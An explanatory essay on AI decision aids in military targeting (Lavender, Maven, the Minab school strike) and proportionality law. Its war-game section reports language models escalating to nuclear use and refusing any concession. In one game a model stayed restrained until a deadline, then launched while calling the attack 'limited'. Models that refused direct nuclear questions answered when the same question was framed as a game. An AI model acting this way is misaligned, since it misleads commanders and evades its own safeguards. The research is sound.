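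The case for faster tools therefore depends on what commanders do with the time they save. Lewis told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that the war has demonstrated a faster sequence from finding a target to attacking it, but argues that analysts must still know when to question the machine. Strike totals cannot show whether speed led to more restraint. Better evidence would include how many attacks commanders cancelled or delayed after receiving new information, and how many weapons they used for each target.

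### Language models in nuclear war games

A language model that drafts courses of action could affect which options a commander sees if the model tends to favour force. Researchers have used war games to look for such tendencies.

Two studies from 2024 tested models that are now several generations old. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the way the researchers framed the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

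In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received only descriptions of these options, without numbers showing which were more extreme. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

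At least one side made nuclear threats or similar signals in every game. The table shows how often each model went further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In the last column, 7% is one case and 14% is two, because each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. Both of GPT-5.2's cases came from simulated accidents, although it had already chosen extreme nuclear options.

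GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of those games. In one game it was restrained for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the last turn. A tester who stopped after turn 18 would have thought the model cautious. The model also described the attack as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets", so a user who read only that explanation might have underestimated what it was proposing. Deadlines were part of particular scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

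No model in the tournament chose any of the eight options that ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. When the models de-escalated, they used less force but gave nothing up. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions unlikely, or that the models' reasoning treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

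If a model used as an adviser had the same tendency, it might leave compromise off the list of options it gives a commander. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the models were playing leaders in a contest that one side would win. An adviser asked to list every reasonable option might well include a concession. The tournament also had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

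How users phrase a request may matter too. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models played a game in which two invented countries, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource. Each side picks a level of pressure from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch), and only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The researchers changed only the language of the prompt and kept the earlier rounds the same, so any difference in the tenth round had to come from the language. The paper's full title suggests asking in Japanese to avoid a recommendation to launch.

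Several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A refusal in a safety test therefore does not show how a model will behave inside planning software that presents the question differently. Launching is also unusually attractive in this game, because it destroys Alpha's opponent, Beta, which cannot retaliate, and wins Alpha the game.

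Nuclear crises are very different from choosing targets in a city, and escalation is only one part of strategy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also tests models on the spread of nuclear weapons and on arms control. To find out how a model's advice affects a real staff, researchers would need to give groups of officers the same crisis, some with the advice and some without, and record the options each group discussed and the one it chose.

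## What the wars in Gaza, Somalia and Iran show

Real campaigns should give more direct evidence about decision aids than experiments or war games. Reporters and monitoring groups have looked closely at the wars in Gaza, Somalia and Iran. But armed forces rarely disclose which strikes involved AI, so much of the evidence is anonymous accounts, leaked findings and outside counts of the dead.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

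Israel acknowledges using the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), a system that recommends targets. Its military wrote on its website in November 2023 that the system extracts intelligence quickly and automatically, and that the goal is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and an analyst's identification. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until early 2023, said that staff had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 in a day.

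Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's article "Lavender" (2024) in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. In their account, Lavender marks people as targets, while another system, the Gospel, marks buildings. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and its list of suspects at one point reached 37,000. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a suspect entered his family home, and the air force often attacked him there.

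The reported error rate of 10% comes from an internal check early in the war. Staff examined several hundred names from the list and found that about 90% belonged to people affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list had no affiliation with Hamas. The number who were not lawful targets could be much larger, because Hamas also governed Gaza and not all its members fought. One officer said the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data.

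Another officer described spending 20 seconds on each name "at this stage" and getting through dozens a day. The main check was whether the person was a man, since the armed groups have no female fighters. "At this stage" suggests there may have been other steps, such as finding the person's house and estimating how many civilians were inside, so the 20 seconds shows how little time some officers gave to one check and may understate how long the whole approval took. *The Guardian* published the same six officers' accounts, so its article is not independent confirmation.

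The Israeli military disputes the officers' account, denying that it uses AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and says analysts must examine each target independently. Part of this dispute is about wording, because software that cross-references data about people can also rank them. The disagreement about reviews is more substantial, but officers could have skipped an independent examination even if the rules required it. To settle the matter, an investigator would need the system's logs to see when a name appeared, who approved it and what that person had opened before approving it.

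The officers also said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 expected civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander. These limits resemble the casualty cut-offs that the United States had by then abandoned. The evidence for them is stronger than for the 20-second reviews. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after Hamas's attack that day, but said it had followed the law.

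The same investigation found that the army used up much of its pre-war database of vetted targets within days. This suggests that Lavender could have increased deaths even if every name on its list had been right, because the army would have had fewer people to attack without a fast source of new names. But commanders set the limit of 20, chose to attack men in their homes and decided what score made someone a target. If they had applied the same rules to a shorter list made by hand, each strike would have been just as dangerous for the suspect's family.

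No public record connects particular deaths in Gaza to Lavender or the Gospel, so nobody outside the Israeli military can estimate how many people would have lived if it had not used these tools. The military told *The Washington Post* in December 2024 that its AI tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage, but supporting that claim would also require strike records.

### Somalia before and after Maven

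Project Maven's object detectors reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by US special forces, in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, takes this date from Katrina Manson's book and compares civilian harm before and after it. Palantir's platform came later. Developers had first trained the detectors on thousands of hours of Somali footage, so the detectors were less likely to fail there than in an unfamiliar country.

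Airwars collects reports of alleged US strikes, including reports from local sources. It grades a report of civilian harm as "fair" if two or more credible sources carry it and US forces were probably or certainly active nearby (Airwars, *US Forces in Somalia*). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the results. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

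| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect the increase in deaths per strike.

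That higher toll is weak evidence by itself. Only about nine of the 64 strikes (one in seven) and 31 of the 153 (one in five) were harmful. With so few, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance, and one attack on a crowded place would noticeably raise the average.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Around the same time, the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have made strikes more frequent, more dangerous, or both.

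Maven may still have contributed to the increase, since one of its aims was to find more targets. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and The Intercept concedes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. To measure Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes made with and without it, under the same rules and in similar places.

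Shabibi concludes more narrowly that the Somali figures contain no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is right, although the figures don't rule out such benefits. Maven might have made each strike somewhat safer while the looser rules increased the danger by more. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that the company has been making this argument more prominently.

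US Africa Command counts far fewer civilian deaths in Somalia than Airwars does. The Intercept (2020) reported that in February 2020 the command maintained that hundreds of air strikes and raids there over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed near El Buur in April 2018. It later raised its total to five deaths, while Airwars estimated between 91 and 167. Five deaths are too few to reveal a trend, so the comparison depends on Airwars's figures. Those figures could also rise if local people and journalists became more likely to report a strike.

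### The vehicle at Barisha

Maven's role in one attack in Syria is much clearer. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most American surveillance focused on the compound, but according to Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

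Barakat, who survived the attack, told NPR that the three men in the vehicle were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. After an NPR investigation, it opened a second review but never released the results.

If Manson's account is correct, the attack might not have happened without the software. The detector correctly identified a vehicle on the road, but it had no information about who was inside or why they were driving past. The commander had to judge that during a raid. This case would count as a success in tests of detection accuracy. If Barakat's account is true, a system that finds more objects can expose more civilians to attack unless its users also have a way to find out who those civilians are.

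### The school in Minab

The most extensively reported case is the American attack on Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) reconstructs the site's history from satellite images and press reports. Later reporting adds an analyst's note from 2019.

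1. The building was originally part of the base. Between 2013 and 2016 a new fence separated the two. Watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The school also had a website for years.

2. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, did not update its database. Its "target coding" still labelled the building as part of the military site. Iran's navy had not been one of the agency's top priorities, according to The New York Times (2026).

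3. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database.

4. The DIA passed the old label to US Central Command, which was running the war. Officers there reportedly produced coordinates for the strike from it without checking it against current images.

5. On the morning of the attack, staff learned that the war had started and began to send the children home. Many parents had half an hour's notice or less and had not arrived when the first missile hit.

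Accounts of the attack conflict. Orenstein puts it between 10:00 and 10:45 and counts three missiles. Airwars (2026) records at least two, and quotes an injured teacher who remembered the first at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. After the first explosion, the girls' principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the next missile hit.

The death toll took months to establish. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people had died. In April the local prosecutor reduced the official figure from 168 to 156, which included 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and a pregnant teacher's unborn child. Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The school taught both boys and girls, although most reports call it a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the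 dead pupils.

### What officials say went wrong

The first leaks came within two weeks, when the New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that a preliminary military inquiry blamed the United States and traced the error to the DIA's coding. Investigators had considered whether AI was responsible, but officials said this was unlikely and that the cause was probably a human error common in wartime. They also said that Anthropic's Claude, which worked with Maven to identify points of interest, did not directly create targets.

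A Bloomberg investigation in September attributed a larger role to software. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes its findings in a newsletter strongly opposed to the Trump administration. The headline overstates those findings, because officials involved in the unreleased inquiry named overreliance on AI as one of several causes, which also included old intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts.

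Staff reportedly used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours, to keep up with the first day's pace of more than 1,000 targets. Some at Central Command also reportedly expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. If they relied on the absence of an alert, they made an error of omission, the kind of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not test.

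Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Both statements may be accurate. If Maven was not designed to check the age of records, it worked as intended, and staff relied on a safeguard that did not exist. Responsibility would then lie largely with whoever trained them, although a supplier whose product replaces hours of vetting should also state which parts it leaves out.

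Three CNN sources describe a different failure, in which staff ignored, for the sake of "expediency", repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The warnings were alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform. If their account is right, staff went ahead despite software alerts that the intelligence was old, rather than relying too much on the software.

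The two reports can both be true if the alerts came from a separate program, or if they concerned the age of a file while staff expected Maven to detect a contradiction in it. Only the full inquiry could show which alerts appeared for Minab and who saw them. The analyst's note of 2019 was separate from the alerts. It described what had changed at the site but reportedly never reached the people planning the strike. They did receive the alerts, which, as far as CNN's sources say, warned only that intelligence was old.

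Fewer people were available to catch the mistake because the Pentagon had cut its civilian harm staff by about 90% as it closed its protection programme. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and no civilian harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Even without time to examine 1,000 targets in depth, a team of ten could have asked for a current picture of every building that shared a wall with a base.

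### What the military has said

The Pentagon has said very little publicly. President Trump at first suggested that Iran had hit the school, although Iran has no Tomahawks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the matter was under investigation and that "we never target civilians". A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck.

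The formal inquiry began in March, under a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command then held on to it, according to Egypt Independent. On 19 May Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Cooper has also testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Lawmakers demanded publication again in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September a Pentagon spokesperson said the investigation was still continuing, while officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

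There is good evidence from satellite images, missile fragments and consistent leaks that the label was outdated and that the United States was responsible. But the account of what staff expected from Maven depends on anonymous officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame the software, the staff cuts or another agency.

### The duty to verify

Orenstein divides the legality of the strike into several questions, starting with distinction. The school was a civilian object, so attacking it was on its face a violation, whatever the planners believed. The United States reads the rule more leniently and accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful. On that reading, whether the strike was a violation depends on how well the planners checked the target.

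Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. In Minab, nearly all the circumstances favoured checking. The building could not move, the attackers had images of the area, and even unclassified pictures showed a school. The United States and Israel also chose the day the war began, so they created much of the time pressure themselves. Orenstein finds it difficult to reconcile the use of data many years old with the duty to do everything feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise calls it a failure to take all feasible precautions.

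The error probably occurred in the second phase of the targeting cycle, when staff develop and validate targets, and later checks would then have relied on the same mistaken information. A lawyer who received a file describing a military building had no obvious reason to object. A collateral damage estimate for an unoccupied building on a base could have been near zero, and that wrong figure would have made the strike appear proportionate. American doctrine nevertheless requires targeting officers to review all the available intelligence rather than accept a database label, so Orenstein holds Central Command responsible as well as the DIA.

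Orenstein also asks whether anyone reassessed the attack after the first missile. If several minutes passed, someone might have seen children in the ruins and stopped the next launch or diverted a missile already in flight. If less than a minute passed, as the injured teacher recalled, the missiles had almost certainly been launched as a group. The question then is why planners sent several missiles without any chance to reconsider.

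A war crime requires more than a breach of these duties. Under the International Criminal Court's Statute, the attacker must intentionally direct an attack at a civilian object. Orenstein argues that a database error falls well short of this if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. To Orenstein, a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law seems more realistic, because it requires only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed to carry it out.

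According to Erfan, the UN has concluded that the strike probably meets the legal definition of a war crime. Part of the disagreement may be about recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case in 2003 that wilfully attacking civilians can include attacking them recklessly, but not merely negligently. Orenstein was also writing in March, before the reports of ignored warnings. If an officer knew that the file was too old to trust and approved the target anyway, negligence describes the decision less well. But the officer could have known that the file was old without knowing that the target was a school.

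### Whether it would have happened without AI

The false label existed long before the war, and planners can make the same mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. A base next to the Strait of Hormuz was also an obvious first-day target. If staff had prepared the same 1,000 targets by hand, with the same database and deadline, they would have had even less time for each, and the school would probably still have been on the list.

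The answer is less clear if, without AI, staff would have prepared fewer targets. A staff that could prepare only 200 might have spent hours on each file and opened a recent image of the base. They might equally have trusted the DIA's label, as others had done for years. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that staff added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, which left more files to review. It is not clear whether the school was one of those locations.

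Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow a question. AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but it can amplify such failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* similarly doubts that "human error" can be separated from the systems that process the intelligence. Orenstein argues more specifically that if Maven took in the old label without checking it, the software may have "laundered" the error by making a neglected database entry look to officers like fresh analysis.

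This is plausible, but it needs evidence about what Maven showed on screen. If Maven displayed the date of the last review beside the label, it did little to obscure how long ago the label had been reviewed. If it displayed only a validated target with coordinates, it left out the date, which might have made an officer pause.

The case that AI was involved is therefore stronger for the campaign's pace and the loss of checks than for the original mistake. AI could also have prevented the strike. A program that compared the DIA's label with a recent satellite image, or searched for the address online, would have had a good chance of finding the playground or the school's website. This was much easier than recognizing a fighter from phone records, because the site was fixed and had looked like a school for about a decade.

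### Changes to Maven after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a second Bloomberg report from September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has added more open-source information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorizes a strike.

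These changes closely address the failure in Minab, and they show that such checks could be built within months. They do not prove that Maven caused the strike, since a force may add a safeguard against an error that began elsewhere. Nobody has published a test of how many outdated records the new checks catch, or how many false alarms they raise. False alarms matter because staff who see hundreds of needless warnings a day may start to dismiss them, as CNN's sources say they did before Minab.

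Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. It also cannot correct the military's authoritative intelligence databases. If the new version had flagged the school, an analyst would still have had to act on the warning, and the DIA's record would still have listed the site as a naval base until somebody changed it.

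## The human judgement that the law requires

The revised Maven can warn an analyst that a record is out of date, but a person still decides whether to attack. Many lawyers believe that the law requires this, and that merely approving what the software proposes is not enough. No treaty says so in those words. Their claim rests mainly on an argument about proportionality:

1. The duty falls on people, because Additional Protocol I addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
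2. They must compare civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit.
3. Without a common unit, nobody can simply calculate the answer. Someone has to evaluate the harm and the advantage in the circumstances of the particular attack.
4. Therefore a person must make that evaluation.

### From "excessive" to a human decision

The treaty's wording supports the first step, but this step proves little by itself. Tax law also addresses people, yet they may use software to calculate what they owe as long as they remain responsible for the result.

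Few lawyers dispute that harm and advantage have no common unit. Yoram Dinstein compares them to apples and oranges. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol calls the assessment a matter of "common sense and good faith" and gives commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement. An ICRC expert meeting on proportionality in 2016 did little to clarify what "excessive" means. Still, people often put unlike things on one scale, as when a court awards money for a lost leg. A rate of exchange between harm and advantage could exist too, but someone has to choose it because there is no common unit.

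Woodcock and Dorsey give the fullest support for the third step. Woodcock argues that a trained model assesses a proposed attack by how well it fits patterns in past data, while a commander has to work out what matters in this case, such as whether the people near a target are civilians or have joined the fighting. Woodcock therefore considers software unfit to recommend whether an attack is proportionate. Woodcock finds software that only supplies information more acceptable, though it can still steer a commander's reasoning. Dorsey adds that staff must repeat the assessment as the facts change, and that software can inform it but never replace it. The ICRC likewise calls for a "human-centred" approach to military AI.

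The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a task that needs evaluation is not necessarily one that only people can do. Some supporters defend this step by arguing that machines evaluate badly. Dorsey cites studies in which language models missed subtle contextual meanings. Such findings date quickly as models improve, which weakens any argument that depends on them.

Others argue that a decision to accept civilian deaths must come from someone who understands what a death is and can answer for it. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, wrote that machines lack "morality and mortality". This argument would hold even if the software became much more capable. But it is a moral claim, and its supporters still have to show that the law adopts it.

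### No express rule

The American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen argued in 2020 that the law of war does not require human judgement. He was writing about autonomous weapons, but the point applies equally to decision aids. States disagree about whether the law requires human judgement.

Supporters often turn to the Martens Clause, first adopted in 1899, which protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a situation. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, but it would not declare nuclear weapons unlawful on that basis alone. The clause is therefore unlikely to outlaw a piece of software by itself. It can more plausibly help lawyers interpret words such as "excessive".

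The reasonable commander standard gives only a little more help. An investigator can ask what a reasonable commander would have decided even if the real one gave the matter no thought, so the standard can be applied without the real commander having reached a conclusion.

### Relying on staff and formulas

Commanders have never made targeting decisions alone. Analysts tell them what a building is, a worksheet estimates how many people will die, and a lawyer may advise that the attack is proportionate. If a commander may accept this advice and these estimates, it is not obvious why advice from software should be treated differently.

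Most of the help commanders get with these judgements concerns facts. A worksheet can provide an estimate that eight people will die, but it leaves the commander to judge whether eight is too many. A lawyer's advice is harder to distinguish from a language model's, because it also covers that judgement. But the commander can ask the lawyer for reasons and argue with them, and the lawyer is bound by the law and can be punished for breaking it. A language model can also give reasons, but they may not be what produced its recommendation.

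Woodcock's minimum for commanders is a basic grasp of how the system works, an explanation of why it gave a particular output, and a justification for how they used it. They do not have to understand all the engineering. It would be hard to get the required explanation from many existing tools.

### Experts who could not agree

The case for human judgement is weaker if people judge badly. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how reliably people apply the proportionality rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialized in law or the ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens. They read two wartime scenarios and judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

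The researchers examined whether the experts' answers converged, whether people responded to relevant facts, and whether they resisted bias. The academics and officers responded well to relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract, while the lay people did not. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. The level of agreement also differed between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers.

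*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, also found that relevant facts affected their judgements of whether targeted killings of suspected terrorists were proportionate. Experts therefore seem to know which facts matter, but not how much weight to give each one.

Two written scenarios cannot reproduce what a commander knows about a campaign, and the participants had no staff to challenge their answers. People would probably agree more about extreme cases, such as killing a hundred civilians to hit one sentry. The law also accepts that reasonable commanders may differ. Still, De Wijze and colleagues conclude that the rule may not reliably protect civilians even when both sides try to obey it.

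This is a serious problem for anyone who defends human judgement because of its quality. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to automate that judgement, because developers would have no agreed answers to train or test the software on. A program trained on the American officers' answers would presumably approve some attacks that the Israeli officers would refuse. The program would be more consistent than a group of people, but only because its developers had chosen whose judgement to copy.

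Because experts cannot agree on a number, Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would concentrate on what a force does before it decides to attack and how it investigates civilian harm afterwards. Software could be part of this process. *In Bello Proportionality*, an article on the philosophical implications of the experiment, expresses doubt that experts can give practical guidance and turns to virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. Virtue ethics fits a requirement of human judgement better because a commander cannot delegate good character to a program.

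### Putting numbers on the law

Software may change how the law works even if people still make the final decision. Armed forces have to give a program precise instructions where the law leaves room for interpretation. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects this to make the law itself more "objective". Statistical certainty at levels set in advance would probably replace the standard of a reasonable commander acting in good faith.

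Vestner gives the example of doubt about whether a person is a civilian. A force might treat 80% certainty as an absence of doubt. If its scores were well calibrated, 100 people who each scored exactly 80% would include about 20 who were not lawful targets. Vestner considers 50% the lowest possible threshold. At 51%, about 49 of the 100 would not be lawful targets, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that presumes people to be civilians in case of doubt.

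A force could treat precautions in the same way. In another of Vestner's examples, it might call a precaution infeasible if the precaution had less than a 20% chance of preventing civilian harm and conflicted sharply with military needs.

Tomasz Zurek and colleagues have built a model of excessiveness. As Vestner describes it, they give numerical weights to civilian harm and to parts of the military advantage, such as ground gained, disruption of the enemy and preservation of the attacker's own forces. They also include probabilities.

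A simpler calculation for the substation case shows how much the result depends on the weights. Suppose the staff value silencing the command post at 50 points, and bombing the transformers has a 90% chance of doing so. The expected advantage is 45 points. If all foreseeable harm counts, the expected toll is 37 deaths.

- If each death weighs 1 point, the harm is 37 points and the attack passes.
- If each death weighs 2 points, the harm is 74 points and the attack is excessive.

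The answer changes at about 1.2 points per death. If only harm that is more likely than not counts, the expected toll is 12 and the answer changes at 3.75 points. The software would do the arithmetic correctly in every case. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers behind the experiment on expert judgement, told the Israel Democracy Institute that his team had hoped experts would help find such a coefficient, but the experts couldn't.

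A formula therefore moves the human judgement to whoever set its weights. That person may have done so years earlier, without knowing about this hospital or this command post.

This could bring benefits. Two officers with the same facts would get the same answer. Governments would have to decide what they mean by words they have left vague for decades, and allies who shared their parameters might develop common standards. Outsiders could challenge a weight of 1 point per death more easily than a commander's private sense of what is excessive, but only if the force published the weight. Vestner recognizes that states may prefer to keep the law vague because this leaves them more freedom.

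The main loss would be in cases that depend on intention. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, this requires, among other things, an act designed to support one side against the other. Software cannot observe that purpose and would have to infer it from behaviour. Someone who runs towards a wounded fighter with a bag may be bringing bandages or ammunition. The same difficulty arises with a wounded soldier, who is protected only if he has stopped fighting.

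Vestner also expects that people would apply the numbers even when they were not using AI, because it is simpler for a whole organization to use one set of definitions. Dorsey fears a similar development. Vestner is less worried and argues that targeting need not become less humane, though there may be less room for emotion and instinct. The effect would depend largely on who set the numbers and whether a commander could depart from them.

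### Verifying a target from a score

Much of the law of targeting concerns facts, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group and whether he is in a particular house. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target does not forbid using a machine's score. But a score only summarizes other evidence, so rereading it does not verify the target.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, examines what the duty demands, using the disputed reports about Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" as an illustration. Discussion of such systems usually concentrates on the operator. Wolf agrees that human oversight is essential but argues that forces must take precautions at every stage:

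- Legal qualification. The force decides who may lawfully be attacked, often as a whole class, such as active members of an armed group. If the class wrongly includes civil defence workers, accurate data will only help the force find more of them.
- Method of classification. Soldiers might identify people when they meet them, analysts might read files, or software might do part of the work. Each method has its own weaknesses.
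- Choice of features. Someone decides which facts count as signs of membership. Phone calls to fighters might be one, but a fighter's doctor and landlord make such calls too.
- Classification. The software or an analyst places each person among the targets or the non-targets.
- Identification and location. The force has to find the person it classified and make sure that it has found the right one.

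Errors at different stages add up. Suppose 90% of the names on a list belong to fighters, and the force finds the right person in 90% of its attacks. If the two kinds of error are independent, the force will aim only 81 of 100 attacks at a fighter on the list. Most of the other 19 will probably be aimed at civilians, even though each stage is 90% accurate.

A useful review would therefore test each stage separately. The reviewer would open the records behind the score, look for evidence the software had not used, and consider whether an innocent explanation fits. Someone would also confirm who was in the house before the attack. The single check that officers described to +972, confirming that the target was a man, would catch women the software had flagged by mistake but would miss any men it had wrongly flagged.

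How much of this is feasible depends on the target. A force can often watch a junior suspect at home for another day. It may not be able to wait while a crew fires rockets, but the firing itself is strong evidence, so the score hardly matters. Developers and commanders can also do much of this long before an attack by testing the software on people known to be civilians, removing misleading features and checking samples of the list.

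### The right attack for no reason

Suppose two commanders each receive a recommendation for a night attack on a command post in an otherwise empty office building. One asks how the staff know the building is empty, gets a good answer and approves. The other approves because the last 200 recommendations turned out well. In both cases the target is genuine and no civilian is hurt.

Neither commander has launched a disproportionate attack. The second may still have broken the duty to verify, which covers what people do before an attack as well as its outcome. If competent staff had checked the building and the commander had good reason to rely on them, there may be no breach. Woodcock treats legal reasoning as shared between commanders, lawyers and other staff, so no single person has to know every reason. The difficulty arises if nobody in the chain knows why the attack is lawful.

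Suppose a van full of cleaners arrives ten minutes before the strike. The first commander knows that the approval depended on the building being empty and can call off the attack. The second can see the van too but doesn't know whether the software has already allowed for cleaners.

Forces can hardly carry out their duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack if nobody knows which facts made the attack acceptable. This duty is a firmer legal basis for requiring human judgement than the Martens Clause. Software might be able to monitor those facts, but as long as people are responsible for stopping an attack, they need to know the reasons for it.

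### An aid that makes fewer mistakes than officers

Suppose a force tests its officers and a decision aid on 1,000 proposed attacks, all of them on people who later prove to be civilians. The officers wrongly approve 50 and the aid approves 10. Further tests in other places give similar results.

Refusing to use the aid to tell fighters from civilians would be hard to defend. The law exists largely to protect civilians, and the duty to take feasible precautions may require a force that has the aid to use it. Woodcock objects to asking whether AI "complies better" than people, because doing so equates an algorithm's output with human judgement and treats the law as if only results mattered. That objection has some force for proportionality. It is much less persuasive when the question is whether a man is a fighter, because the aid would have spared 40 people.

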